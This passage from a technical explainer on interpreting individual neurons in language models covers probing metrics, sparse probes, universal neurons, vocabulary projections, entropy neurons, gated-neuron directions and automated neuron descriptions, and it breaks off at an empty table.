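|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Variance explained by the label | 8% | 80% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 9% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average precision | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the neuron was an excellent detector of legal language. AUC has the same misleadingly high value in both columns.

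### The bigram test

Shabalin and Piotrowski encountered this problem with real neurons. They compared how well neurons and the learned units of transcoders detect bigrams, or two-token phrases. They sampled 1,500 bigrams from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and selected the best neuron and the best transcoder unit for each bigram. The selected neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988, which looks close to perfect.

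They then checked the passage that activated each selected unit most strongly. This passage contained the target bigram 75.6% of the time for transcoder units and close to 0% of the time for neurons.

The two results are compatible. An AUC of 0.988 means that, on average, 1.2% of the comparison tokens activate the neuron more strongly than an occurrence of the bigram does. If the comparison tokens resembled ordinary text, that would be about 12,000 tokens in every million, while the bigram might occur only a few times. A neuron that responds mainly to something else can therefore reach a very high AUC if it also responds moderately to the bigram. Picking the best neuron out of thousands makes finding one like this more likely.

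Checking only the passage that activates a neuron most strongly is a strict test, since a neuron could respond reliably to the bigram and even more strongly to something else. But such a neuron also fails the requirement of being inactive when its concept is absent. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons do not represent these bigrams monosemantically at all, and that a unit can have a high probing score without representing the concept.

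The result may not hold for every architecture. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, neurons matched the target in 20.1% of cases. This model has many separate feed-forward networks in each layer and uses only a few on each token, so it has many more neurons than an ordinary model that does a similar amount of computation per token.

### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success shows that the information is somewhere in the layer without showing where. Gurnee and colleagues limited the probe to k neurons:

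p = s(b + w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ)

The a's are the neurons' activations, the w's and b are weights the probe learns, and s is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability. With k = 1, the probe is a threshold on a single neuron. Retraining the probe with larger k shows how many neurons it needs to predict well.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million possible pairs and 4.8 billion possible triples. For small sets, the researchers first kept only the neurons whose mean activation differed most between the two classes, then used an optimization method that provably finds the best set among them. For larger sets, they trained a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time.

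They applied the method to more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the best single neurons they found responded to the kind of document the model was reading. One fired on French text, another on Go code, and another on documents from the US patent office.

To find the French neuron, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over passages from the European Parliament and trained probes to predict the language. These averages can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they also recorded the activation on every token. They then set the neuron's activation to zero. In the smallest model, this raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, doing this to one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

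In 2023 this was some of the clearest evidence that a language model could dedicate a neuron to a broad property of text. The researchers thought such neurons were probably monosemantic, but considered this extremely difficult to prove. To prove it for the French neuron, someone would first have to decide what "French" includes, because the neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French. They would then have to search billions of tokens for other meanings, and a random sample could miss a rare one.

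If a probe does badly with one neuron and well with several, the concept may be in superposition, or it may be made of parts that have their own neurons. For example, a layer could have separate neurons for soccer players, baseball players and other kinds of athlete, and a probe for athletes would need all of them. Only one of these neurons would fire for each athlete, whereas several would fire together if the concept were in superposition. This check fails for a concept such as "living female soccer player", because neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer would also fire together. The researchers did make a case for superposition from compound words such as "social security".

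For similar reasons, a bigger model can score lower at k = 1. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting in online posts. None of these would detect capitals in general as well as the small model's neuron, though each might have a clearer meaning.

### Expert units

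Researchers who wanted to steer models towards a topic developed another method, which scores each neuron by its average precision at separating sentences that contain a concept from sentences that don't. They call a neuron an expert if its score exceeds a cutoff. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *ExpertLens*) used this method to compare concepts in Pythia models with human judgments.

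For each concept, a language model wrote 400 sentences, half in the style of stories and half factual. These were compared with 1,000 sentences about other concepts, and cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.9 were tried. The sets of expert neurons were fairly stable, with an overlap of about 0.8 between different samples of sentences.

With 400 positive and 1,000 negative examples, a random ranking has an average precision of about 0.29, so even the lowest cutoff is above chance. The strictest cutoff is easier to meet than it looks because there are so few negatives. If the legal-language neuron fired on these examples at the rates we gave it, its average precision would be about 0.91, enough to qualify as an expert even at that cutoff. This is only an illustration, because the real method scores sentences rather than tokens. When Fedzechkina and colleagues used 2,000 negatives in a pilot study, the sets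 of experts became less stable at high cutoffs. They suggest that the extra sentences activated more neurons with several meanings, or that more of the negatives mentioned the target concept, as a sentence about cats may also mention dogs.

For their main result, they measured how similar two concepts are to a model by the overlap between the concepts' sets of expert neurons, then compared this with people's similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the 70-million-parameter model, 0.77 for the 1-billion one and 0.79 for the 12-billion one. Agreement between people was 0.84. Cosine similarity between the model's final-layer vectors for single words had a correlation of only 0.25 with people's ratings.

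This is good evidence that related concepts activate related sets of neurons, but it could be true even if no single neuron were specific to one concept. The match with human ratings was best at the lowest cutoff, which includes the weakest experts. In the largest model, 42% of the neurons that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". Such a neuron may represent animals, and it would be wrong to call it a dog neuron just because it passed the test for dogs.

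### Neurons that recur across training runs

All the scores so far need a label, so they can miss a neuron with a clear meaning that nobody thought to test. One way to find such neurons without labels is to train several models from different random starting weights and look for neurons that fire on the same text in each. A neuron that recurs across models is less likely to be an accident of one training run. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) had already proposed using correlations between networks to find important neurons.

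In their 2024 paper, Gurnee and colleagues did this with five training runs of GPT-2. For each neuron in one model, they calculated its Pearson correlation with every neuron in each of the other four, over 100 million tokens, and kept the best match in each model. A search through tens of thousands of candidates will turn up some high correlations by chance. They therefore repeated it with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the best match found that way:

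excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

The baseline also tests whether the neuron axes are special. If they weren't, random mixtures would match about as well as neurons do.

They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they don't claim a principled basis for that cutoff. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met it. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but was 4.2% in GPT2-small.

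The neurons that passed usually fired rarely and strongly, and the researchers used several hundred automatic tests to sort many of them into families. The most common kind responds to a single word or word fragment and is found mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found neurons that respond most strongly to the letter itself and next most strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to grammatical features such as negation and plurals, or to topics, including places in Canada, Japan and Latin America.

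*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed universal neurons through training, again in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early, and more than 80% were still universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss.

Gurnee and colleagues took the low share as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because two models could divide the same material differently. For example, one model could have a single neuron for capital letters while the other has three. All four neurons could have clear meanings without any close match in the other model. The models were also small, and the share differed more than threefold between two sizes of GPT-2.

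A match also does not prove that a neuron has only one meaning. Frequent tokens dominate a correlation over ordinary text, so two neurons can match closely because both respond to a common word, even if they respond to quite different rare words. The researchers suggest this may be one reason they found so many near-duplicate neurons within a single model.

### How the test can mislead

What a score can show depends on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a neuron that responds to politicians. If all the examples are names of people, the test can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. It also can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people if the negatives are random tokens, because few random tokens refer to people.

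They met a version of this problem when searching for neurons that respond to the titles of scientific papers. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95, but fewer than half of its firings were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score. Here the correct label was easy to find, since "titles" covers both, but a neuron with two unrelated meanings could have had the same score.

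Very common tokens cause the opposite problem, because they can outweigh all the others. Voita and colleagues had to exclude the start-of-text marker from their search for token detectors, since it accounts for most of the firings of many neurons.

Ranking neurons with a probe introduces its own errors. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) examined the common practice of ranking neurons by importance with a probe, then judging the ranking by how well the same probe performs with the top neurons. The paper studied the 768 coordinates of the word vectors in two multilingual models, but the same reasoning applies to feed-forward neurons.

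They tried different combinations of probes and rankings on grammatical properties such as number and gender, in nine languages and three layers. In about half of the 156 cases, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than another did with its best ranking. High accuracy may therefore reflect a good probe rather than a good choice of neurons. They also gave each word a random label and checked how well the probes could learn these labels, which showed that one probe was partly memorizing which words had which label.

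Another ranking used only the difference in each neuron's average value between the classes. This ranking gave less accurate probes than the others, but changing the neurons it selected had more effect on the model's predictions. A neuron can carry information about a concept even if the model makes little use of that information.

### Word form mistaken for meaning

A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about both finance and rivers may be responding only to the word, even though it seems to have two unrelated meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to measure how often researchers count such neurons as evidence of superposition.

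They compared the feed-forward activations for pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design. The target words in a pair are either the same or different, and so are their meanings. The test covers 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the results with a ratio, in which each term is the average similarity between the activations for that kind of pair:

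R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

A positive ratio means that a shared word makes the activations more alike than a shared meaning does. The ratio was positive in every model. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning, which gives a ratio of 0.45. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 as the layers got deeper.

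The similarity may arise merely because the model carries the word's identity forward from its input. Ait Hou and Hwa propose to rule this out by checking whether the ratio is higher in the feed-forward layers than in the token embeddings. The ratio for the embeddings is between 0.71 and 0.88, so at least the deeper layers of GPT-2 fail this check, although the paper treats it as passed. The similarity is real either way, but the feed-forward layers may reduce it rather than create it.

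For each word, they also picked out the individual neurons that fired most consistently on it and most distinctively compared with other words, without using any information about meaning. They then compared each neuron's average activation between two meanings of the word. In GPT-2, the difference was less than 0.5 standard deviations for 67.3% of these neurons and more than 2 for only 0.1%. Most neurons that detect an ambiguous word therefore respond to it similarly whatever it means.

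The mistake can also make a neuron look more concept-like than it is. If every test sentence about banking contains the word "bank", a neuron that responds to the word will score as well as one that responds to the subject. An expert-unit test has the same problem if nearly all its sentences use the concept's name.

Word form appears to explain more of the evidence for polysemantic neurons when one counts input pairs than when one counts neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard scores to their data, about 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word. They tested only ambiguous words, so that figure applies only to those. Correcting the scores for word form removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's layer 6, and from an average of 10.4% across all layers. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction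 covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

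## How are a neuron's directions compared with tokens and other vectors?

All the scores so far depend on a sample of text, which can leave out the inputs a neuron responds to. A neuron's weights don't change with the text, and they are quicker to examine. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of every neuron in less than a minute per model, but needed about 25 hours to find the strongest activations of one model's neurons on 20 million tokens. Weights alone don't show how often or how strongly a neuron fires, so researchers usually check findings from weights against activations.

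### The tokens a neuron promotes

Researchers call a token's score from the unembedding matrix its logit. Since a·v is one of the terms in the final residual stream, the neuron's direct effect on the logit of token t is

direct effect = a(eₜ·v) / s

where eₜ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix and s is the number by which the last normalisation layer divides the residual stream. For a positive activation, the products eₜ·v rank the vocabulary from the tokens that the neuron promotes most to those that it suppresses most.

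Suppose a neuron has the output direction v = (0, 0.5, −1), and the unembedding rows for " an", " a" and " the" are (0, 1, −1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0.5). Their dot products with v are 1.5, −1 and 0. With an activation of 2 and s = 1, the neuron raises the logit of " an" by 3, lowers that of " a" by 2 and does not change that of " the". A gated neuron with an activation of −2 would lower the logit of " an" by 3 and raise that of " a" by 2. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so Gurnee and colleagues centre the unembedding matrix first, which removes any effect that is the same for every token.

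*We Found an Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) describes a neuron that promotes the token " an". A vocabulary projection makes this kind of effect easy to see, but it doesn't show when the neuron fires. English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so a neuron that promotes it at the right moments has to depend on some prediction of the word that follows "an", and the output direction doesn't show where that prediction comes from.

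Many neurons have no such obvious meaning. In layer 13 of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, one neuron's top five tokens are "hazi", "unders", "Lak", "OK" and "igrants", and its largest product is 0.08. Another neuron's top five are four versions of "coming" and the token "Up", and its largest product is 0.31. Every vector has a top five, so the list alone is not evidence that a neuron has a meaning. The size of the largest product helps in judging this, but it can mislead. A third neuron's largest product is only 0.09, yet four of its top five tokens are forms of "connect" and "disconnect". These rankings ignore the product's sign, so the neuron may promote some of these tokens and suppress the others.

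### What counts as a close match

Dot products scale with the lengths of the vectors, so researchers often use the cosine, v·w / (|v||w|), instead. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

We can judge whether a cosine is large by comparing it with the cosines between random vectors. If we rotate the space until the first of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. By symmetry, the cosine has a mean of zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, about 0.02 for the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream.

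The best match in a long list will be larger. The chance that one random cosine exceeds t is roughly e^(−dt²/2), so among N candidates we expect about N·e^(−dt²/2) to exceed it. Setting this number to 1 gives

best match ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neuron poles, so a random vector's highest cosine with any of them would be about 0.09. Shabalin and Piotrowski count a transcoder's unit as corresponding to a neuron only if the cosine is above 0.6 or 0.7, which random vectors would essentially never reach. The random baseline is higher when directions in small models are compared with token vectors. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so a random direction's cosine with its closest token would be about 0.17.

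Real weight vectors don't point in all directions equally, which can raise the baseline a lot. If all the vectors in a set share a component that makes up half of their squared length, any two of them have a cosine of about 0.5. If the vectors lie mostly in 100 of the 2,560 dimensions, the formula gives a best match of about 0.45 instead of 0.09. Tokens also have near-copies, such as "school" and "School", so several related tokens at the top of a list are not independent evidence.

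Some of this unevenness comes from the learned weights of a normalisation layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in many layers of Gemma models, a handful of neurons or transcoder units point along these weights. Those vectors dominated a comparison between whole layers and transcoders until the researchers divided the weights out.

An empirical baseline can account for unevenness even when its source is unknown. If neurons' input directions resemble their own output directions, a researcher could also compare each input direction with the output direction of a different neuron in the same layer. If these mismatched pairs have cosines similar to those of the matched pairs, the resemblance is a property of the layer and is weak evidence about individual neurons.

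### The tokens a neuron detects

We can also compare a neuron's input direction with tokens. In the first layers, the residual stream still consists largely of the current token's embedding, the vector the model looked up for it. The dot product of the input direction with each embedding therefore gives a rough ranking of the tokens that activate the neuron. In the last layers, the residual stream contains more information about the next token, so it is usually better to compare the input direction with the unembedding matrix.

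GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, but many models use two, and the choice of matrix can change which tokens a neuron's directions seem to represent. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that fires on "Egypt". With the unembedding matrix, it appears to predict "ian", as in "Egyptian". With the input embeddings, "Egypt" appears for both of its input directions and for its output direction. Another neuron in the same layer fires on "Ireland". The unembedding matrix gives a mixed list of tokens for its linear input direction, while the input embeddings put "Ireland" among the top tokens for all three directions. The researchers did not pick these neurons systematically, so the examples show that the choice of matrix can matter, but not how often it does.

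Token embeddings are less useful for understanding a neuron that responds to context. In *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) used labelled text to test whether input directions pick out concepts in the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium. The thesis covers 12 linguistic properties, such as whether a token is a repeat. For each property, Kearney found the single direction whose dot product with the residual stream best separates examples from non-examples, where chance accuracy is 50%.

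At the input to the feed-forward layer in layer 5, the best of that layer's input directions identified repeated tokens with 94% accuracy. The best output direction reached 87%, and the best single coordinate of the residual stream reached 62%. The comparison with coordinates is somewhat unfair, because there are 4,096 input directions and only 1,024 coordinates. But there are as many output directions as input directions, so a difference in number can't explain the gap between them. For other properties the differences in accuracy were small. The best input direction identified the third-to-last token of a sentence with 64% accuracy at the same point, and the other kinds of direction reached 61% or 62%.

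### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Reading token lists one neuron at a time is slow, so Gurnee and colleagues used three statistics to summarize each neuron's effects on the whole vocabulary. Variance measures how much the effects differ between tokens. Skew is positive if the extreme effects are mostly increases and negative if they are mostly decreases. Kurtosis, used earlier to measure sparsity, is high when a few tokens stand out from the rest. The table shows all three for hypothetical neurons in a model with a 100-token vocabulary. As before, a normal distribution has a kurtosis of zero.

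| Type of neuron | Effects on the 100 tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 on two tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.02 | 6.9 | 45 |
| Suppression | −1 on two tokens, 0 on the rest | 0.02 | −6.9 | 45 |
| Partition | +0.5 on half, −0.5 on the other half | 0.25 | 0 | −2 |
| Entropy | +0.01 on half, −0.01 on the other half | 0.0001 | 0 | −2 |

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that recur across training runs of GPT2-medium. One is a prediction neuron that promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Another is a suppression neuron that acts against tokens containing an opening parenthesis, and a third is a partition neuron that promotes tokens beginning with a space and suppresses the others. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. The pattern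 was similar in all five training runs and in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Suppression neurons fire much more often when the next token actually belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one alone.

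The method is harder to apply to gated neurons, because a negative activation turns promotion into suppression. Gerstner and Schütze guess the usual sign of the activation from the angle between the neuron's two input directions, though they don't consider this very reliable. They assigned only 2,735 (0.8%) of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B to any of the roles that Gurnee and colleagues define. This figure depends heavily on the cutoffs. For instance, they fixed the number of partition neurons at 1,000 and required an extremely high kurtosis for prediction and suppression neurons. The other 99.2% may still have consistent effects on the vocabulary.

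### Neurons that regulate confidence

The entropy neuron in the table barely changes any logit. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron like this in the last layer of GPT2-medium. Its effects on the vocabulary had the lowest variance of any neuron in the model, but its weights were the 15th largest. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful.

Such a neuron can act through the last normalisation layer, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, s. If the neuron adds a large vector that has almost no direct effect on the logits, s grows and all the logits shrink. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron doubles s, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The ranking is the same, but the prediction is less confident. These neurons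 are called entropy neurons because entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the tokens.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out where such a vector can go. They decomposed the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each one affects the logits. For roughly the last dozen directions, the effect is close to zero. They then measured how much of a neuron's output direction lies in the k weakest directions:

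ρ = |V₀ᵀv| / |v|

The columns of V₀ are the k weakest directions. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively in these directions, whereas a random vector would have a ρ of about √(k/d), or 0.125 for k = 12.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated this with the divisor s held fixed. Fixing s made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. A vocabulary projection treats s as a constant, so it misses these neurons' main effect. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

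One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active on repeated text, where models tend to be very confident. The researchers gave the model a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row, and on the second pass capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass. This lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

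Some entropy neurons have counterparts that do the opposite. In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that makes the model more confident and whose output direction has a cosine of −0.886 with the entropy neuron's. They also found that increasing the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, so the mechanism may be more complicated than this account.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which promote or suppress each token in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One such neuron in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. The researchers think this is because the model tends to predict common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. We might expect the opposite effect from the tokens alone, so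 even a correct list of promoted and suppressed tokens can mislead readers about a neuron's effect on the predictions as a whole.

### A neuron's own input and output

Kearney compared every output direction in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J with every input direction in the same model. In most layers, the output directions were closest to input directions in the same layer, and many neurons matched themselves. Kearney had expected the closest matches to be with neurons in the next few layers. The thesis plots output directions whose best match has a cosine of at least 0.4. For random vectors, we would expect the best match to have a cosine of about 0.15, given GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 neurons and 1,024 dimensions.

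A neuron that writes along its own input direction changes the reading that activated it. If we ignore normalisation, the new reading is

w·(x + av) = w·x + a(w·v)

Suppose w and v have length 1 and the reading and the activation are both 4. The reading then falls to 0.8 if the cosine between w and v is −0.8, and rises to 7.2 if the cosine is 0.8. Kearney calls the first kind of neuron an erasure neuron and the second a preserve neuron. The thesis suggests that erasure neurons remove information the model no longer needs, while preserve neurons protect information from interference by other neurons. In a few examples from an early layer of GPT-2, removing a single erasure neuron made the layer's output along that neuron's input direction much more strongly correlated with the original reading, so the other neurons in the layer did not compensate for its removal.

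For gated neurons, Gerstner and Schütze compare the output direction v with the linear input direction u and the gate direction g. They count a cosine as large if its absolute value is above 0.5, which gives six classes. The sign of the cosine with g doesn't matter, because u and v can change sign together without changing the neuron's output. The shares in the table are for OLMo-7B.

| Class | Cosine of u and v | Cosine of g and v | What the neuron does | Share |
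|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Large, positive | Large | Strengthens the direction it detects | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Large, positive | Small | Strengthens u's direction if the gate is open | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Large, negative | Large | Weakens the direction it detects | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Large, negative | Small | Weakens u's direction if the gate is open | 3.5% |
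| Proportional change | Small | Large | Adds or subtracts g's direction, depending on u | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Small | Small | Writes a direction unlike either input | 54.6% |

The orthogonal class is less distinct than its name suggests. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 counts as small in this classification, although it is about 19 standard deviations from zero. Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons around zero, and many neurons in the orthogonal class belong to clusters centred above or below it. Many of these neurons may therefore write something related to what they detect. For example, a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could have a moderate cosine.

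In all 12 gated models they studied, the median cosine between u and v is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. They suggest that the earlier neurons add related information to a concept and the later ones remove what the model doesn't need to predict the next token, but they had not yet tested this by ablation. In GPT-2, by contrast, neurons with opposed directions are mostly in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all neurons with very high firing rates have almost opposite input and output directions, and that these neurons are mostly in the first quarter of the network. They don't claim to understand why, but such neurons may clear information out of the residual stream.

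A negative cosine can also be hard to interpret. One depletion neuron in OLMo-7B weakens "again" in some contexts but strengthens it where it is a plausible next word and already weakly present. The strengthening is one of the cases in which the dip in Swish reverses the signs.

### One direction for each pole of a gated neuron

To compare a gated neuron with something that has a single input direction, such as a unit in a transcoder, we need to combine g and u. Shabalin and Piotrowski do this separately for each pole. Write G = g·x for the gate reading and U = u·x for the linear reading, so that a = σ(G)U. When G is large and positive, Swish is almost the identity and the activation is approximately GU. The gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to x raises the activation fastest, is then

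∇a ≈ Ug + Gu

If U is about as large as G, the gradient points along u + g. If U is about as large but negative, it points along u − g. In the second case the activation is negative, so moving along u − g brings it closer to zero, and the negative pole gets stronger in the opposite direction, g − u. Another way to see this is to rewrite the product:

GU = ¼[((g + u)·x)² − ((g − u)·x)²]

When the gate is open, the activation is strongly positive if x lies mostly along g + u and strongly negative if x lies mostly along g − u.

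The approximation needs a large positive gate reading and a linear reading of similar size. In our first example, the gated neuron had g = (1, −1, 2), u = (−1, 0, 2), G = 4 and U = −1. At that input, the negative activation grows fastest roughly along (5, −1, −6), which has a cosine of only 0.62 with g − u but 0.97 with −u. When the gate reading is much larger than the linear reading, the linear input direction determines most of the change.

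The direction of u + g also depends on the lengths of g and u. Doubling u and halving v changes this direction, even though it leaves the model's output unchanged. The formula therefore works only if training happens to give the two vectors suitable lengths. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. This supports using the formula for strong activations in that model, but not for weak ones.

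Combining the directions also helps with the double checking that Gerstner and Schütze describe. Suppose g = (1, 0), u = (0, 1), and a token's embedding points along (1, 1). The embedding has a cosine of 0.71 with each input direction but 1 with their sum, so the sum identifies the token more clearly. Gerstner and Schütze use the same example to explain why two different input directions are useful. If g and u were identical, the neuron could be strongly positive anywhere in half of the plane, but when they are at right angles, both readings must be positive, which limits strong positive activations to a quarter of it.

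### Effects through later layers

A vocabulary projection covers only the direct path from a neuron to the logits. A neuron in the last layer has no other path, but a neuron in an earlier layer can also change what every later layer does.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that switch attention heads on and off. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens, dividing a fixed total of attention among them. Heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text, which contributes very little to the head's output. In the median head of GPT2-medium, the output from that token is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A neuron can therefore turn a head off by increasing the head's attention to the first token.

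To find such neurons, the researchers took the dot product of each neuron's output direction with the direction that makes a given head attend to the first token. They then tested high-scoring neurons by removing their contribution from the head's input. Removing the contribution of one layer 4 neuron reduced a layer 5 head's attention to the first token and made the head's output larger. Looking at the tokens closest to that neuron's output direction would not reveal this role.

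Comparing the neuron with one later component at a time can also miss effects that many neurons produce together. If 100 neurons each write a vector of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.05 with a later neuron's input direction, together they affect that neuron as much as five neurons writing vectors of length 1 exactly along that direction, even though each of the 100 cosines is far below a threshold of 0.5.

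## How are neurons described in words, and how are the descriptions tested?

Labelled samples and weight comparisons work best when a researcher already has an idea of what a neuron represents. That idea usually comes from reading the passages that activate the neuron most. People used to describe neurons by hand, but language models now write most of the descriptions and often test them.

### Labels written by people

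Geva and colleagues found their neurons for "substitutes" and for time ranges by hand. They sampled ten neurons from each of their model's 16 layers and collected the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 passages. They called a pattern shallow if it was a repeated word or phrase, and semantic if it was a shared topic.

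The annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and 65% to 80% of the passages fitted at least one. The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow, and a neuron's passages often ended in the same word. Layers 10 to 16 had mostly semantic patterns, where passages could share a topic without sharing any words.

One passage could fit both a shallow pattern and a semantic one, for example by being about television and ending in the word "episode", so an average of 3.6 patterns doesn't mean that a neuron had 3.6 unrelated meanings. The threshold for a pattern is also low, at three passages out of 25, and people are good at finding patterns. The number of patterns the same annotators find in 25 random passages would be a useful baseline.

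### Automated descriptions

Labelling every neuron in a model this way would take far too long. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), then at OpenAI, automated the work for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Their method has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL over a large sample of text and save the excerpts that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts, with each token's activation rescaled to a number from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description of what activates the neuron.
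3. Give GPT-4 the description and some excerpts without their activations, and ask it to predict the activation on every token. Researchers call this simulation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the description's score.

Suppose the description is "legal language" and a test excerpt reads "The court dismissed the appeal today". The neuron's real activations on the six words are 0, 6, 3, 0, 9 and 0, and the simulator predicts 0, 8, 5, 0, 8 and 0. The correlation is 0.95, so the description looks excellent. We then add the excerpt "Whisk two eggs slowly", where the real activations are 0, 0, 9 and 0. The excerpt contains no legal language, so the simulator predicts four zeros, and the correlation over all ten words falls to 0.65. The score depends heavily on whether the test includes text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description.

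Feldhus and Kopf report that about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 0.3%, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because both GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are old models.

A low score in the 2023 test didn't show that a neuron lacked a clear meaning. GPT-4 may have described a simple neuron poorly, and Bills and colleagues noted that models often write summaries that are too broad. The simulator may also have misapplied a good description, and the 0-to-10 scale discards detail. Feldhus and Kopf add that a high score is hard to interpret too, because the simulator may simply be good at guessing patterns. In some later tests, the simulator predicts only whether a passage activates the neuron, which is easier but still relies on a second model.

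The next large effort was *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), by Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. They described the 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using chat logs as well as web text and treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They generated several candidate descriptions and kept the one that gave the best simulation. Picking the best of several candidates raises the score partly by luck, so a fair final score has to come from excerpts not used to choose the description.

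Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also described neurons using the tokens they promote. This could help with neurons like the "John" neuron, whose effect on the output is much easier to describe than the text that activates it.

Automatically generated labels still vary widely in quality. Shabalin and Piotrowski show several neurons from Gemma 3 27B, each with a label and four example passages. One neuron in layer 41 is labeled "apology", and all four of its passages contain a form of that word. Another, in layer 31, is labeled "emotional markers", but two of its four passages contain dates and times.

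### When the strongest examples mislead

A description can fit a neuron's strongest firings and still be wrong about most of the others. The hypothetical legal-language neuron fired on 10,000 tokens in a million, 900 of which were in legal clauses. Suppose now that its firings vary in strength.

| Firings, strongest first | Average activation | Number of firings | On legal language | Share on legal language |
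|---|---|---|---|---|
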